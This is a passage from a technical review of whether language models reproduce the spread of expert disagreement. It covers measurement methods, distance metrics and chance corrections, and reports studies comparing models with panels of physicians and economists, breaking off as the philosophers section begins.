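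### Is the available information narrowing?

Some researchers fear a "knowledge collapse", in which people get more and more of their information from language models and so see a shrinking range of ideas. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied that information is. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the replies into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, their measure of diversity is

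$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Diversity here is the effective number of different claims. Two equally common claims give a diversity of 2, but if one makes up 90% of the total, it falls to about 1.4.

The diversity of claims rose in most model families between late 2022 and 2025, but every model was less diverse than the top pages of a Google search. The most diverse model, GPT-5, had an effective 2,621 claims per topic, and the search pages had at least 3,110, or 18.7% more. Letting models draw on retrieved web pages raised their average diversity from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries compared, the models' claims on topics tied to that country matched English Wikipedia more closely than Wikipedia in the local language.

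GPT-5 is now several generations old, so the gap may have changed. Wright and colleagues did not measure whether the claims were true, and mistakes can make a source more diverse. They also compared what many people would see in total, but one person who reads a single search result may well see fewer views than someone who asks a model to describe a dispute.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, studied which ideas models mention more or less often after developers train them further for release. They asked base models, which have had only pretraining, and the released versions for the best or most promising way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the larger released versions as in the base models. Alternative economic systems and other social or political approaches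 became rarer. On poverty and homelessness, the released versions mentioned universal basic income more often and reform of landlords' practices less often.

These shifts matter if millions of people ask such questions, because an idea that models rarely mention may drop out of public debate. But base models are not a panel of experts, so a narrower range than theirs isn't necessarily further from expert opinion. The prompts also asked for the best solution in a short answer, which encourages models to give the most likely one. Peter and colleagues accept that diversity is not a goal in itself, since further training also removes false and harmful content. Their most encouraging result is that ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, kept a broader range of solutions than the general-purpose models.

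Another danger is that models can deteriorate when they learn from text that other models have written. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and then trained each group on its own combined output for ten rounds. They scored the models on how well they predicted human-written Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly, and the group of four had the best average over all ten rounds. The experiment used models with at most 355 million parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and did not test factual accuracy. Still, it supports getting variety from several different models, though it doesn't support having one model answer the same question at random.

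### Simulated panels

When a model is simulating experts rather than giving advice, its answers should vary as theirs would. Suppose a hospital wants to test a questionnaire before sending it to physicians, and has a model play 25 of them. If the real panel would split 14–11 on the newborn case, a model that answers "continue" 25 times has failed, even though each answer is defensible.

A simulated survey also has to include answers that would be bad advice, even though it makes sense to limit actual advice to reasonable answers. A health agency planning a campaign against unnecessary antibiotics needs to know if 30% of doctors would prescribe them for a cold. A model that gave only the correct answer would hide the problem the agency wants to fix.

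If the hospital only wants the overall percentages, the model can simply state them. It needs individual answers when it wants to study how physicians interact or how their views fit together. Take a committee of three physicians drawn at random from a profession that splits 56–44. The chance that they all agree before any discussion is

$$0.56^3 + 0.44^3 \approx 26\%$$

A model that always says "continue" would put the share of physicians who would continue treatment at 100%, and the hospital might conclude that it needs no procedure for resolving disagreements. The simulated physicians also have to match how real physicians' answers relate to each other, as well as the percentages on each question. If the physicians who would continue treatment also tend to oppose strict limits on intensive care, the simulated physicians who would continue it should tend to oppose those limits too.

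Some evidence suggests that models do badly at reproducing the variation in people's answers without special effort. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues with games in which players sometimes earned more by choosing differently from one another. Human players did so, but the language models kept making similar choices. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each model reply in a set, and found that models acting as judges matched the human ratings less well on replies where people's preferences differed. Simulated panels may therefore be least reliable on questions where people disagree, which is where researchers would most want to use them.

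## Measuring how well sampled answers match expert opinion

To find out whether a model reproduces a split among experts, researchers can follow six steps:

1. Fix the question and its options, and give the model the same wording that the experts saw.
2. Choose how to read the model's distribution, since different methods can give very different results.
3. If the method involves sampling, draw enough answers to keep chance variation small.
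4. Compute a distance between the model's distribution and the expert distribution.
5. Subtract the distance that chance alone would produce.
6. Compare the model's distance from the panel with the distance between two halves of the panel.

### Four ways to read a model's distribution

The quickest method is to read the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters just before it answers. If the prompt labels continuing treatment "A" and extubation "B", a single call might give 97% for A and 3% for B. This works only if the service reveals them and a single token identifies each option. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) warns that first-token probabilities might not match the answer a model writes when it can begin with words such as "My answer is".

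Models that reason before answering cause another problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasoning may already have settled on an answer. Suppose a model's reasoning favours continuing in 56% of conversations and extubation in the rest. At the end of any one conversation, the probability of the letter for continuing would be close to 0% or 100%, even though the model's answers split 56–44 overall.

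Repeated sampling avoids both problems. It takes more compute, but it is the most direct test of distributional pluralism because it measures the answers different users would receive.

Having the model write a sequence of draws in one reply, such as "ABBABA", takes less compute. These draws aren't independent, because each letter can depend on the earlier ones. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for long lists of random digits, some lists repeated every ten values. Across lists, the first values also didn't follow the requested distribution. A user who asks for advice gets only one answer, which is more like the first letter of a sequence than the whole sequence, so a model can write a well-balanced sequence and still give nearly every user the same advice.

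The remaining method is to ask for the stated distribution.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three of these methods on surveys of political opinions, cultural values and interest in books. They asked models to answer as members of groups such as Democrats or women, and measured the total variation distance from the group's real answers:

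| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Written sequence of 30 draws | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Stated distribution | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |

Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.363. All three models did worse than this when measured by their next-token probabilities, but better when measured by the distributions they stated. Two studies of the same model could therefore have reached opposite conclusions if each had used only one of these methods.

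In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar gap with repeated sampling. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from surveys of the American public, each as 100 different personas. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the public's, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the percentages directly. When they repeated some questions 50 times with the same persona, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases.

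### Why stated distributions usually match better

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found that stated distributions match people better than next-token probabilities mainly because they spread probability across the answers more realistically. In an international survey of values, the top answers from the two methods were about equally close to the public's top answer, but the next-token probabilities were far too concentrated. The paper measures concentration with normalized entropy, which is 0 if all the probability is on one answer and 1 if every answer is equally likely. Across three sets of opinion questions and six models, normalized entropy averaged 0.75 for people, 0.85 for stated distributions and only 0.32 for next-token probabilities.

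Meister and colleagues' results support this explanation. Adjusting the temperature of GPT-4's next-token probabilities about halved their distance, from 0.550 to 0.273. Temperature changes the spread of the probabilities but not the order of the answers, so much of the original error must have been in the spread. However, the same adjustment barely helped Llama 3 70B.

Models also fail to sample from distributions they are given. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it could describe the distribution correctly. Newer models have the same difficulty. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Each model chose one of the servers only about once in a thousand calls. This kind of test is a useful control, because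 a model that can't reproduce a split written in its prompt may fail to reproduce a panel's split even if it has judged the panel correctly.

A model's stated distributions don't always match human opinion better than its sampled answers do. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether messages were offensive or abusive. On messages about Brexit, its stated percentages were a distance of 0.36 from the annotators' votes, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for its sampled answers. The annotators were unanimous on 69% of the messages in that dataset, and the stated percentages often showed disagreement where there was none. Because a test made up mostly of disputed questions will therefore favour stated distributions, and one made up mostly of settled questions can favour sampling, evaluations should report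 results separately for the two kinds.

Small models may lack accurate information about the distribution. In Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), *Sample What You Say*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote lists of probabilities that were as wrong as its draws, with a median distance of 0.71. Even larger models' good scores are good only by comparison. On two of Meister and colleagues' datasets, GPT-4's stated distributions had a distance of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for ordinary people guessing other people's opinions, and few researchers would replace a survey with such guesses. All these comparisons used the public or paid annotators, so the gap could differ for panels of experts.

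Even an accurate stated distribution is a poor guide to what a model will advise. Liu and colleagues found that, on average across three models, the most likely answer in the stated distribution differed from the most likely answer by next-token probability on 37% of questions. They propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions. Across six models, the mixture agreed with the model's most likely answer 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated distribution alone. However, its average distance from human opinion was 0.338, compared with 0.288 for the stated distribution. The mixture may be a useful summary, but users don't receive answers drawn from it. To test whether a model's advice varies as experts' advice does, it is better to report the sampled and stated distributions separately.

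### Choosing a distance

Total variation distance has a simple interpretation: it is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for it to match the panel. If the panel splits 56–44 and the model always recommends continuing, the distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|1 - 0.56| + |0 - 0.44|\big) = 0.44$$

This measure doesn't show whether the model has dropped an answer. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose answers split 70/20/10 and a model whose answers split 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten holds. A model whose answers split 60/30/10 is at the same distance but still gives all three answers.

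The Jensen-Shannon divergence distinguishes these two models. It compares the panel's distribution $P$ and the model's distribution $Q$ with their average, $A = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{A(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{A(y)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.057 for the model that drops the minority answer and 0.010 for the one that keeps it. Unlike the simpler Kullback–Leibler divergence, on which it is based, it stays finite when one distribution gives an answer zero probability. It is harder to interpret, though, and researchers report it in different forms. For the model that always recommends continuing, it is 0.27 with base-2 logarithms and 0.18 with natural logarithms. Some researchers report the square root, which is 0.52 in base 2. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask authors to state which version they used. The divergence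 can be small even when a model drops a rare answer, so it is worth listing any answers that experts gave and the model never did.

Neither measure takes account of the order of the options. Suppose every economist on a panel answers "agree" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model that always answers "strongly agree" and one that always answers "strongly disagree" both have a total variation distance of 1, although the first is much closer. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale. If $F_P(k)$ and $F_Q(k)$ are the shares of answers at or below option $k$, and there are $m$ options, the normalized distance is

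$$W = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\big|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\big|$$

It is 0.25 for the model that always strongly agrees and 0.75 for the one that always strongly disagrees.

The Wasserstein distance assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, and it cannot account for answers such as "no opinion" that are not on the scale. It can also miss polarisation. If half a panel strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees, a model that always answers "uncertain" and one that always answers "strongly agree" both get a distance of 0.5. The total variation distance is 1 for the first model, because nobody on the panel chose "uncertain", and 0.5 for the second.

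Flat distributions can also score well without reflecting any knowledge. Many researchers report $1 - W$ as an alignment score. On a five-point scale, a model that divides its answers evenly can't score below 0.5, whatever the panel thinks. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) were surprised that DeepSeek-R1's stated distributions matched opinion in Mongolia so well, and suggested that the model had learned about the country indirectly. In their later paper, Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions for how closely another model matched local opinion. They offered a simpler explanation there, that Mongolian answers and the model's percentages were both spread almost evenly. When they used their less flat mixture instead, Mongolia fell to tenth.

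The entropy gap is the entropy of the model's answers minus that of the experts' answers. It shows whether the model varies too little or too much. A panel split 56–44 has an entropy of 0.99 bits and a model that always recommends continuing has an entropy of zero, so the gap is −0.99 bits. But the gap doesn't show whether the model and the experts favour the same answer. If a panel favours continuing by 90% to 10% and a model favours extubation by 90% to 10%, the gap is zero even though the total variation distance is 0.8. Pavlovic and Poesio found examples of this in their data. When averaging over questions, researchers should use the absolute values of the gaps so that too much variation on one question doesn't cancel out too little on another.

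Researchers can also test whether a model's answers vary more on the questions that divide experts more. They compute the entropy of the model's answers and of the experts' answers to each question, then correlate the two. Chandak and colleagues found an average rank correlation of −0.005 between 12 models and their panel of physicians. A high correlation wouldn't prove a good match, because a model with a tenth of the panel's entropy on every question would have a perfect one. A low correlation can also be ambiguous, because a model that gives ten identical answers to almost every question has little variation in entropy to correlate with the panel's.

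Total variation distance is probably the best main measure for questions with unordered options, and Wasserstein distance is a useful addition for ordered ones. The entropy gap helps explain a mismatch.

### Correcting for chance

Even a model that matched the panel perfectly would rarely produce the panel's exact shares in a small sample. In ten draws from a 56–44 distribution, the most likely result is six recommendations to continue and four to extubate, which has a distance of 0.04. A split of four to six has a distance of 0.16, and a split of eight to two has a distance of 0.24. Across many such samples, the average distance is about 0.13.

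Arabi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average distance that a perfect sampler would have after the same number of draws. If $\hat{p}_n$ is the distribution of the model's $n$ answers, $\hat{q}_n$ is the distribution of $n$ draws from the target $q$, and $TV$ is the total variation distance, then

$$\text{excess } TV = TV(\hat{p}_n, q) - E\big[TV(\hat{q}_n, q)\big]$$

For a model that recommends continuing ten times out of ten, the excess is 0.44 − 0.13 = 0.31. An excess of zero means the model did as well as a perfect sampler would on average.

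The correction matters most when questions have different numbers of options or researchers draw different numbers of answers. With ten draws, a perfect sampler has an average distance of 0.13 on the newborn case but 0.24 on a question where experts split evenly among five answers. Without the correction, the second question would look harder for the model to match.

| Draws | Chance distance, 56–44 split | Chance distance, even five-way split | Excess for a model that always recommends continuing |
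|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The last column shows a weakness of the correction. A model that always gives the same answer has no chance variation, so its true distance is 0.44 however often researchers ask. Subtracting 0.13 makes it look closer to the panel than it is. Excess distance therefore compares the model with a perfect sampler and does not estimate the model's actual distance from the panel. More draws make the correction negligible, and Arabi and colleagues used at least 500. Researchers who can take only ten draws should report the uncorrected distance as well.

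Ten draws can still be enough to rule out a match, since a model that sampled perfectly from a 56–44 split would give ten identical answers only about once in 300 tests. But they can't show that a model never recommends extubation, because a model that recommends it 10% of the time would still recommend continuing in all ten draws in 35% of tests. Small samples also make entropy look too low. Ten answers sampled perfectly from a 56–44 split have an average entropy of 0.91 bits instead of 0.99.

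### Comparing the model with half of the panel

The excess correction treats the 56–44 split as exact, even though it comes from only 25 physicians. To allow for the panel's sampling error, researchers can randomly divide the panel into groups of 12 and 13, measure the distance between them, and average the result over many such divisions. For a 14–11 split, the average distance is 0.16.

They can then replace the 12 physicians with 12 answers from the model and compare those with the other 13 physicians. A model that always recommends continuing has an average distance of 0.44, far above 0.16. A model with a distance of about 0.16 would match the panel as well as another group of physicians does, and a smaller distance would require it to reproduce chance variation in one small sample. The groups have to be the same size in both comparisons because larger samples differ less by chance. Results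 for a single question vary a lot depending on how the physicians are divided, so the comparison is more useful when averaged over many questions.

Chandak and colleagues instead used the differences between individual physicians as the reference. They estimated each physician's priorities among values such as patient autonomy and avoiding harm, and measured how far these were from the other physicians' priorities. They then checked whether each model's distance from the physicians fell within the same range. This tests whether a model could pass for one member of the panel. Each physician answered each case only once, so a model that never varies its answers can pass this test and still fail to reproduce the panel's disagreement.

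### How the test conditions can mislead

A test at temperature zero hides the model's underlying probabilities, but it is the right test if users receive answers at that setting. Raising the temperature often doesn't help much. On some of Jang and colleagues' test questions, the scores of the top two answers differed by more than 14. A gap of 14 would require a temperature of $14/\ln(7/3) \approx 16.5$ to produce a 70–30 split, but the highest setting available was 2. At that setting, the second answer would appear only about once in 1,100 draws.

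Many tests force the model to choose one option. Chandak and colleagues wrote cases that had no obvious third option and made it difficult to defer the decision. That made it easier to compare the models with the physicians, who faced the same choice. But a model that picks "continue" every time in such a test might describe both options to a parent in an ordinary conversation. To see what the model tells users, the researchers would need a second test without the forced choice.

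The order of the options can affect a model's answer. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose at random among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire". It favoured "up", but when they listed the same words in a different order, it favoured "left" and "right". Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring any particular option, but it can make a model falsely appear to match the panel. A model that always picked the first option would recommend continuing in about half of the conversations. Its distance from the panel would be only 0.06, even though it hadn't responded to the medical facts. Researchers can detect this by recording the order in each conversation and checking whether the answers depend on it.

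Wording causes a similar problem. A model might always recommend continuing when asked "What should we do?" and always recommend extubation when asked "What would you advise?". Testing only one wording would show no variation, while pooling both would show an even split. Jang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the question in open-ended survey tasks greatly increased the variety of answers, while changing spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Users phrase their questions differently, so a test should include several wordings and report the spread of answers both within each wording and overall.

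Dropping refusals can make a poor match look excellent. Suppose a model refuses to advise in 60 of 100 conversations, recommends continuing in 22 and recommends extubation in 18. If the researchers drop the refusals, as Pavlovic and Poesio did with invalid answers, the remaining answers split 55–45 and the distance is 0.01. If they count refusal as an answer that no physician gave, the distance is 0.60. Neither figure is enough by itself, so researchers should report both the refusal rate and the distance among the remaining answers. If experts could also abstain, researchers should treat those abstentions the same way as the model's refusals.

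When models answer in free text, researchers have to label each reply with the option it recommends. They often use a second model for this, and *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, includes this method. Chandak and colleagues' second model agreed with a human reviewer on all 50 replies they checked, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a model that always recommended continuing would appear to recommend extubation in 6% of conversations, so labelling errors would look like real variation. The second model also needs a category for replies that recommend neither option or present both equally, or it will label them with recommendations they don't contain.

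### The right spread for the wrong reasons

When a model's answers are too concentrated, any change that makes them more varied will usually improve its score, even random noise. Jang and colleagues shuffled the options, reworded the questions and moved the description of the persona, which reduced the average distance from public opinion from 0.46 to 0.36. Random noise could have had a similar effect, so they checked whether the new variation reflected real differences between people.

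When the options were reordered, Democratic and Republican personas differed clearly on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27, and the correlation between the size of the gap between them and the real gap rose from 0.57 to 0.68. Noise would have affected both groups in the same way and blurred the differences between them. In two other models, the pooled answers moved towards the distribution that the model had stated, and ended up closer to it than to an even split. The added variation was therefore at least partly meaningful, though the researchers couldn't explain why reordering the options had this effect.

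For simulated panels, another test is whether answers to different questions go together as they do among experts. Suppose 14 of the 25 physicians would continue treating the newborn, and 14 oppose strict limits on intensive care. Twelve physicians do both, two would continue but support limits, two would extubate but oppose limits, and nine would extubate and support limits. The correlation between the two answers is

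$$\frac{12 \times 9 - 2 \times 2}{14 \times 11} \approx 0.68$$

A model that drew each answer independently from a 56–44 distribution would match the panel exactly on each question, with a total variation distance of zero. But only 31% of its simulated physicians would both continue treatment and oppose limits, compared with 48% of real physicians, and the distance for pairs of answers would be 0.33. Researchers can detect this mismatch only if the same simulated physician answers both questions, for example in one conversation, because there is no reason to expect answers from unrelated conversations to correlate.

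Matching correlations is harder than matching percentages and takes more data. With 25 physicians, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.68 runs from about 0.4 to 0.85. Even a model that matched every correlation might give different reasons from the physicians'. Wu and Bodhwani argue that claiming a model reproduces people's reasons requires evidence about those reasons as well as the answers. For the newborn case, researchers could ask the physicians why they would continue or extubate, and check whether the model gives the same reasons about as often.

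## What tests against physicians, economists and philosophers found

Researchers have compared language models with panels of physicians, economists, philosophers and professional forecasters. Chandak and colleagues used medical dilemmas such as the newborn case, and *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) used statements about economic policy. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) had models play individual philosophers, and *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024) had a model play economic forecasters.

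Only Chandak and colleagues measured distributional pluralism directly, by asking each model the same question ten times.

| Study | Experts and questions | How the models answered | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | 25 physicians, 50 dilemmas | 12 models, ten times per dilemma, temperature 1 | Whether one model's advice varies as the panel's does | What a model advises when nobody lists the options |
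| Gürdal and Torul | 179 economists, 885 statements | 15 models, once per statement, temperature 0 | Whether a model's single answer matches the modal answer, and whether models agree | How one model's answers would vary |
| Shi and Haupt | 277 philosophers, 100 questions | 7 models, once per philosopher's profile, temperature 0 | How much a simulated panel varies from profile to profile | Whether a model reproduces disagreement among philosophers with the same profile |
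| Hansen and colleagues | About 40 forecasters per quarter, 1999–2023 | Mainly GPT-4o mini, playing each forecaster, temperature 1 | Whether a simulated panel's forecasts spread as real ones do | How much of the spread comes from the profiles and how much from sampling |

### Physicians

Chandak and colleagues wanted dilemmas that depend on values rather than on medical evidence. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones, and physicians reviewed 110 of the drafts. They rejected 60, often because the choice depended mainly on clinical evidence or the patient's right to decide already settled it. Each of the 50 remaining cases sets at least two of four values against each other: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and fairness (justice).

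The panel's median entropy was 0.855 bits, equivalent to an 18–7 split. The middle half of the cases had splits ranging from roughly 22–3 to 16–9. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had support from more than 70% of the physicians.

The models hardly varied at all. For 11 of the 12, the median entropy was zero, so they gave ten identical recommendations in at least half of the cases. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. A model that matched an 18–7 split would be that consistent only about 18% of the time:

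$$0.72^{10} + 10 \times 0.72^{9} \times 0.28 \approx 0.18$$

Even for a 22–3 split, the figure would be 66%. The models are therefore far too consistent to be sampling from anything like the panel's distribution.

The models' answers varied on roughly a fifth of the cases, but these weren't especially the cases that divided the physicians. The correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and that of the physician panel's answers ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 and averaged close to zero.

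One possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to answer as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose and retested ten of the models, about 99% of the replies still recommended one option, and the median entropy remained zero. But the prompt still listed both options, so a parent who describes the situation in their own words might get a different kind of reply.

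The models also responded to the meaning of the sentences about values, not just to particular phrases. When Chandak and colleagues reworded those sentences, the three models they tested departed from their usual recommendation in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when they saw the original text again. When the researchers reversed the meaning, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, the figure rose to 23%.

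The explanations were less one-sided than the recommendations. Chandak and colleagues listed the values that favoured each option and checked how many of them the model's reply discussed. On average, the replies covered 86% of the values on each side. A second score, for how much of the reply discussed each side's values, was lower at 61%, perhaps because models wrote more about the values behind their own choice.

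Chandak and colleagues count this as Overton pluralism, but it is a weak form, because a reply that mentions the risk of harm only to dismiss it still scores well. A parent who reads such a reply learns that there are considerations on both sides, but not that many physicians would recommend the other option.

#### Differences between models

Different models often gave different advice. Chandak and colleagues used each model's choices across the 50 cases to estimate how much weight it gave to each of the four values. The physicians as a group gave autonomy a weight of 43.7%. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave it 6% to 13%, which put them further from the panel than 95% of individual physicians were. The other eight models were within the physicians' range.

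The models' priorities differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.100 between models and 0.114 between physicians, a difference well within the range expected by chance. A patient who consulted several models might therefore get varied advice, but a hospital that used only one would give every patient advice based on the same priorities.

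The estimated priorities are less certain than the models' consistency, because the priorities depend on judgments about which option serves which value. Eight physicians made those judgments again without seeing the original ones, and their judgments matched the originals 70% of the time. With the new judgments, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, although the ranking of the models by distance from the panel changed little.

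Newer models may be even more consistent. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave at least nine identical recommendations in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. An update can therefore reverse the advice nearly every user gets on a question. Physicians decide separately, so the profession's advice is unlikely to reverse overnight.

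The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly recruited through academic medical centres, who gave about an hour of their time. Another panel would probably have split differently on many cases. That matters a lot for judging which model is closest to physicians, but much less for the main result, because a panel would have to be nearly unanimous on most cases to match the models.

It also isn't clear that a model is more rigid than a single physician, who might give the same answer every time if asked ten times. The test shows a model behaves more like one physician than like a panel.

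### Economists

Gürdal and Torul used the Clark Center's US, European and finance panels. Their data contain 45,983 answers from 179 economists to 885 statements, published between November 2011 and January 2026. They told 15 models to answer as an expert academic economist, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each model also gave a short reason and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

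Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the panel's most common answer on 64.6% of the statements, the highest rate, followed by GPT-5.2 with 63.6%. Grok 4.1 was last with 45.2%. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was within one step of the most common answer 96.6% of the time.

Gürdal and Torul call these match rates accuracy, though they acknowledge that the modal answer may be wrong and may be held by only 40% of the panel. On average, an economist chose the modal answer 52.4% of the time, less often than 13 of the 15 models did. A model that sampled from the panel's distribution would also score about 52%, while a model that always gave the modal answer would score 100%. A higher score is therefore not evidence of distributional pluralism, and a score well above 52% is, if anything, evidence against it.

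#### The missing "strongly agree"

The most striking result is that the models almost never strongly agreed with anything. Gürdal and Torul report that 13.1% of the economists' responses were "strongly agree", compared with 0.1% of the models'. Their percentages for economists include the 17.9% of cases in which an economist had no opinion or did not answer, an option that the models didn't have. Leaving those cases out gives a fairer comparison:

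| Answer | Economists with an opinion | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

Some of this gap comes from asking each model once at temperature zero. If, on every statement, 16% of economists strongly agreed and 41% agreed, a model that had learned these shares exactly and gave the most common answer would never answer "strongly agree". The right comparison is therefore with the share of statements on which "strongly agree" was the panel's most common answer, which is probably lower than 16%.

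But always giving the modal answer can't be the whole explanation, because that should suppress "strongly disagree" even more than "strongly agree". Fewer economists choose "strongly disagree", yet the models used it almost as often as the economists did. The models seem to avoid strong agreement in particular.

Gürdal and Torul argue that the models express more conviction in their reasons than in their answers. For each statement, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five sample justifications, one for each point on the scale, and used a text-comparison model to measure which of these each model's own reasons most resembled. This method assigned 22.3% of the probability to "strongly agree".

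This evidence is weaker than it looks, because much of the extra spread may be measurement error. A sentence that supports "agree" may closely resemble one that supports "strongly agree", so the method could spread probability across both even when the model's view is moderate. Answers inferred this way matched the panel's most common answer only 29% to 38% of the time, far less often than the answers the models actually chose.

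#### Confidence and contested questions

The models' confidence ratings averaged 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists. Grok 4.1's rating was among the highest, at 8.4, although its answers matched the panel's least often.

A model that recognises disagreement should be less confident on statements that divide economists. All of the main models were less confident on such statements, but by very different amounts. When the standard deviation of the economists' votes was half a step larger, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence was about 1.25 points lower and Grok 4.1's only about 0.35 points lower. A reader could therefore learn something about how divided economists are from Claude's confidence, but very little from Grok's.

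The models' expected calibration error (lower is better) ranged from 0.06 for GPT-5.2 to 0.39 for Grok 4.1, and 13 of the 15 models had a lower error than the economists, who scored 0.22. This comparison is misleading because it counts economists as wrong whenever they disagree with the modal answer. An economist who is confident in a minority view makes the experts look badly calibrated even if that view is correct. The most confident economists matched the modal answer less often than moderately confident ones did.

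The models' answers were also further from the most common answer on contested statements. Their average error was 0.43 steps larger for each step in the standard deviation of the economists' votes, and another 0.08 steps larger for every ten percentage points of economists who answered "uncertain". After adjusting for both, Gürdal and Torul found that models did not do significantly worse on recent statements, so disagreement seems to matter more than a statement's age.

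Part of this pattern is unavoidable because when economists are spread almost evenly over several answers, a few votes can decide which answer is most common, and even a model with excellent knowledge of economics will often miss it. Disagreement, uncertainty and the year together explained only about 9% of the variation in error, so most of what makes a statement hard for models must be something else.

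#### Agreement between models

On average, two models gave the same answer to 69.4% of the statements, while two economists gave the same answer to 39.1%. On the one-third of statements that divided economists most, the figures were 61.0% for models and 31.2% for economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often (69.2%) as models from the same company (70.8%).

Models use fewer of the five answers, so they would agree fairly often by chance. If everyone drew answers at random from the shares in the table above, two models would agree about 44% of the time and two economists about 28%. A standard correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

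$$\frac{0.694 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} \approx 0.46 \qquad \frac{0.391 - 0.28}{1 - 0.28} \approx 0.16$$

The models still agree much more than the economists do. Again, temperature zero accounts for some of the difference. If every model gave the answer it rated as the leading view among economists, the models would agree with each other far more than individual economists do, even if each model represented the split accurately.

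Differences between the two studies may explain why this result seems inconsistent with the finding that models' medical priorities are about as diverse as physicians'. Chandak and colleagues compared priorities inferred from many choices, using cases in which neither option was clearly better, while Gürdal and Torul compared answers to individual statements. Many of the economic statements have been the subject of published research, and all the models were probably trained on much of the same research. A second opinion from another company's model may therefore be more useful for a dilemma about values than for a question about trade policy.

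#### Memory and the choice of economists

The Clark Center publishes its results, so models may have seen the panel's answers in training. To test this, Gürdal and Torul looked at two older models whose training data ended several years before the latest statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 steps on statements published just after its training data ended, while Claude 3 Haiku's didn't change significantly. With only two models and different results, it's hard to say how much memory contributes in general. But a good match on old statements doesn't show that a model could predict how economists will split on a new one.

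The models also matched some economists slightly more often than others. On the same statement, most models were 0.7 to 3 percentage points more likely to agree with a Nobel laureate than with other panelists. All 15 matched the US panel more often than the European one, by up to 3.2 points among the five models that Gürdal and Torul tested formally. A model used as a stand-in for economists would therefore slightly overrepresent the views of Nobel laureates and the US panel.

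### Philosophers

Shi and Haupt tested whether models can simulate a panel of philosophers. They told each model to answer the 100 questions of the PhilPapers survey as each of 277 philosophers in turn. Each prompt gave the philosopher's university, doctorate, areas of specialisation and other interests, taken from public profiles. Shi and Haupt then compared the models' answers with the philosophers' own published answers.

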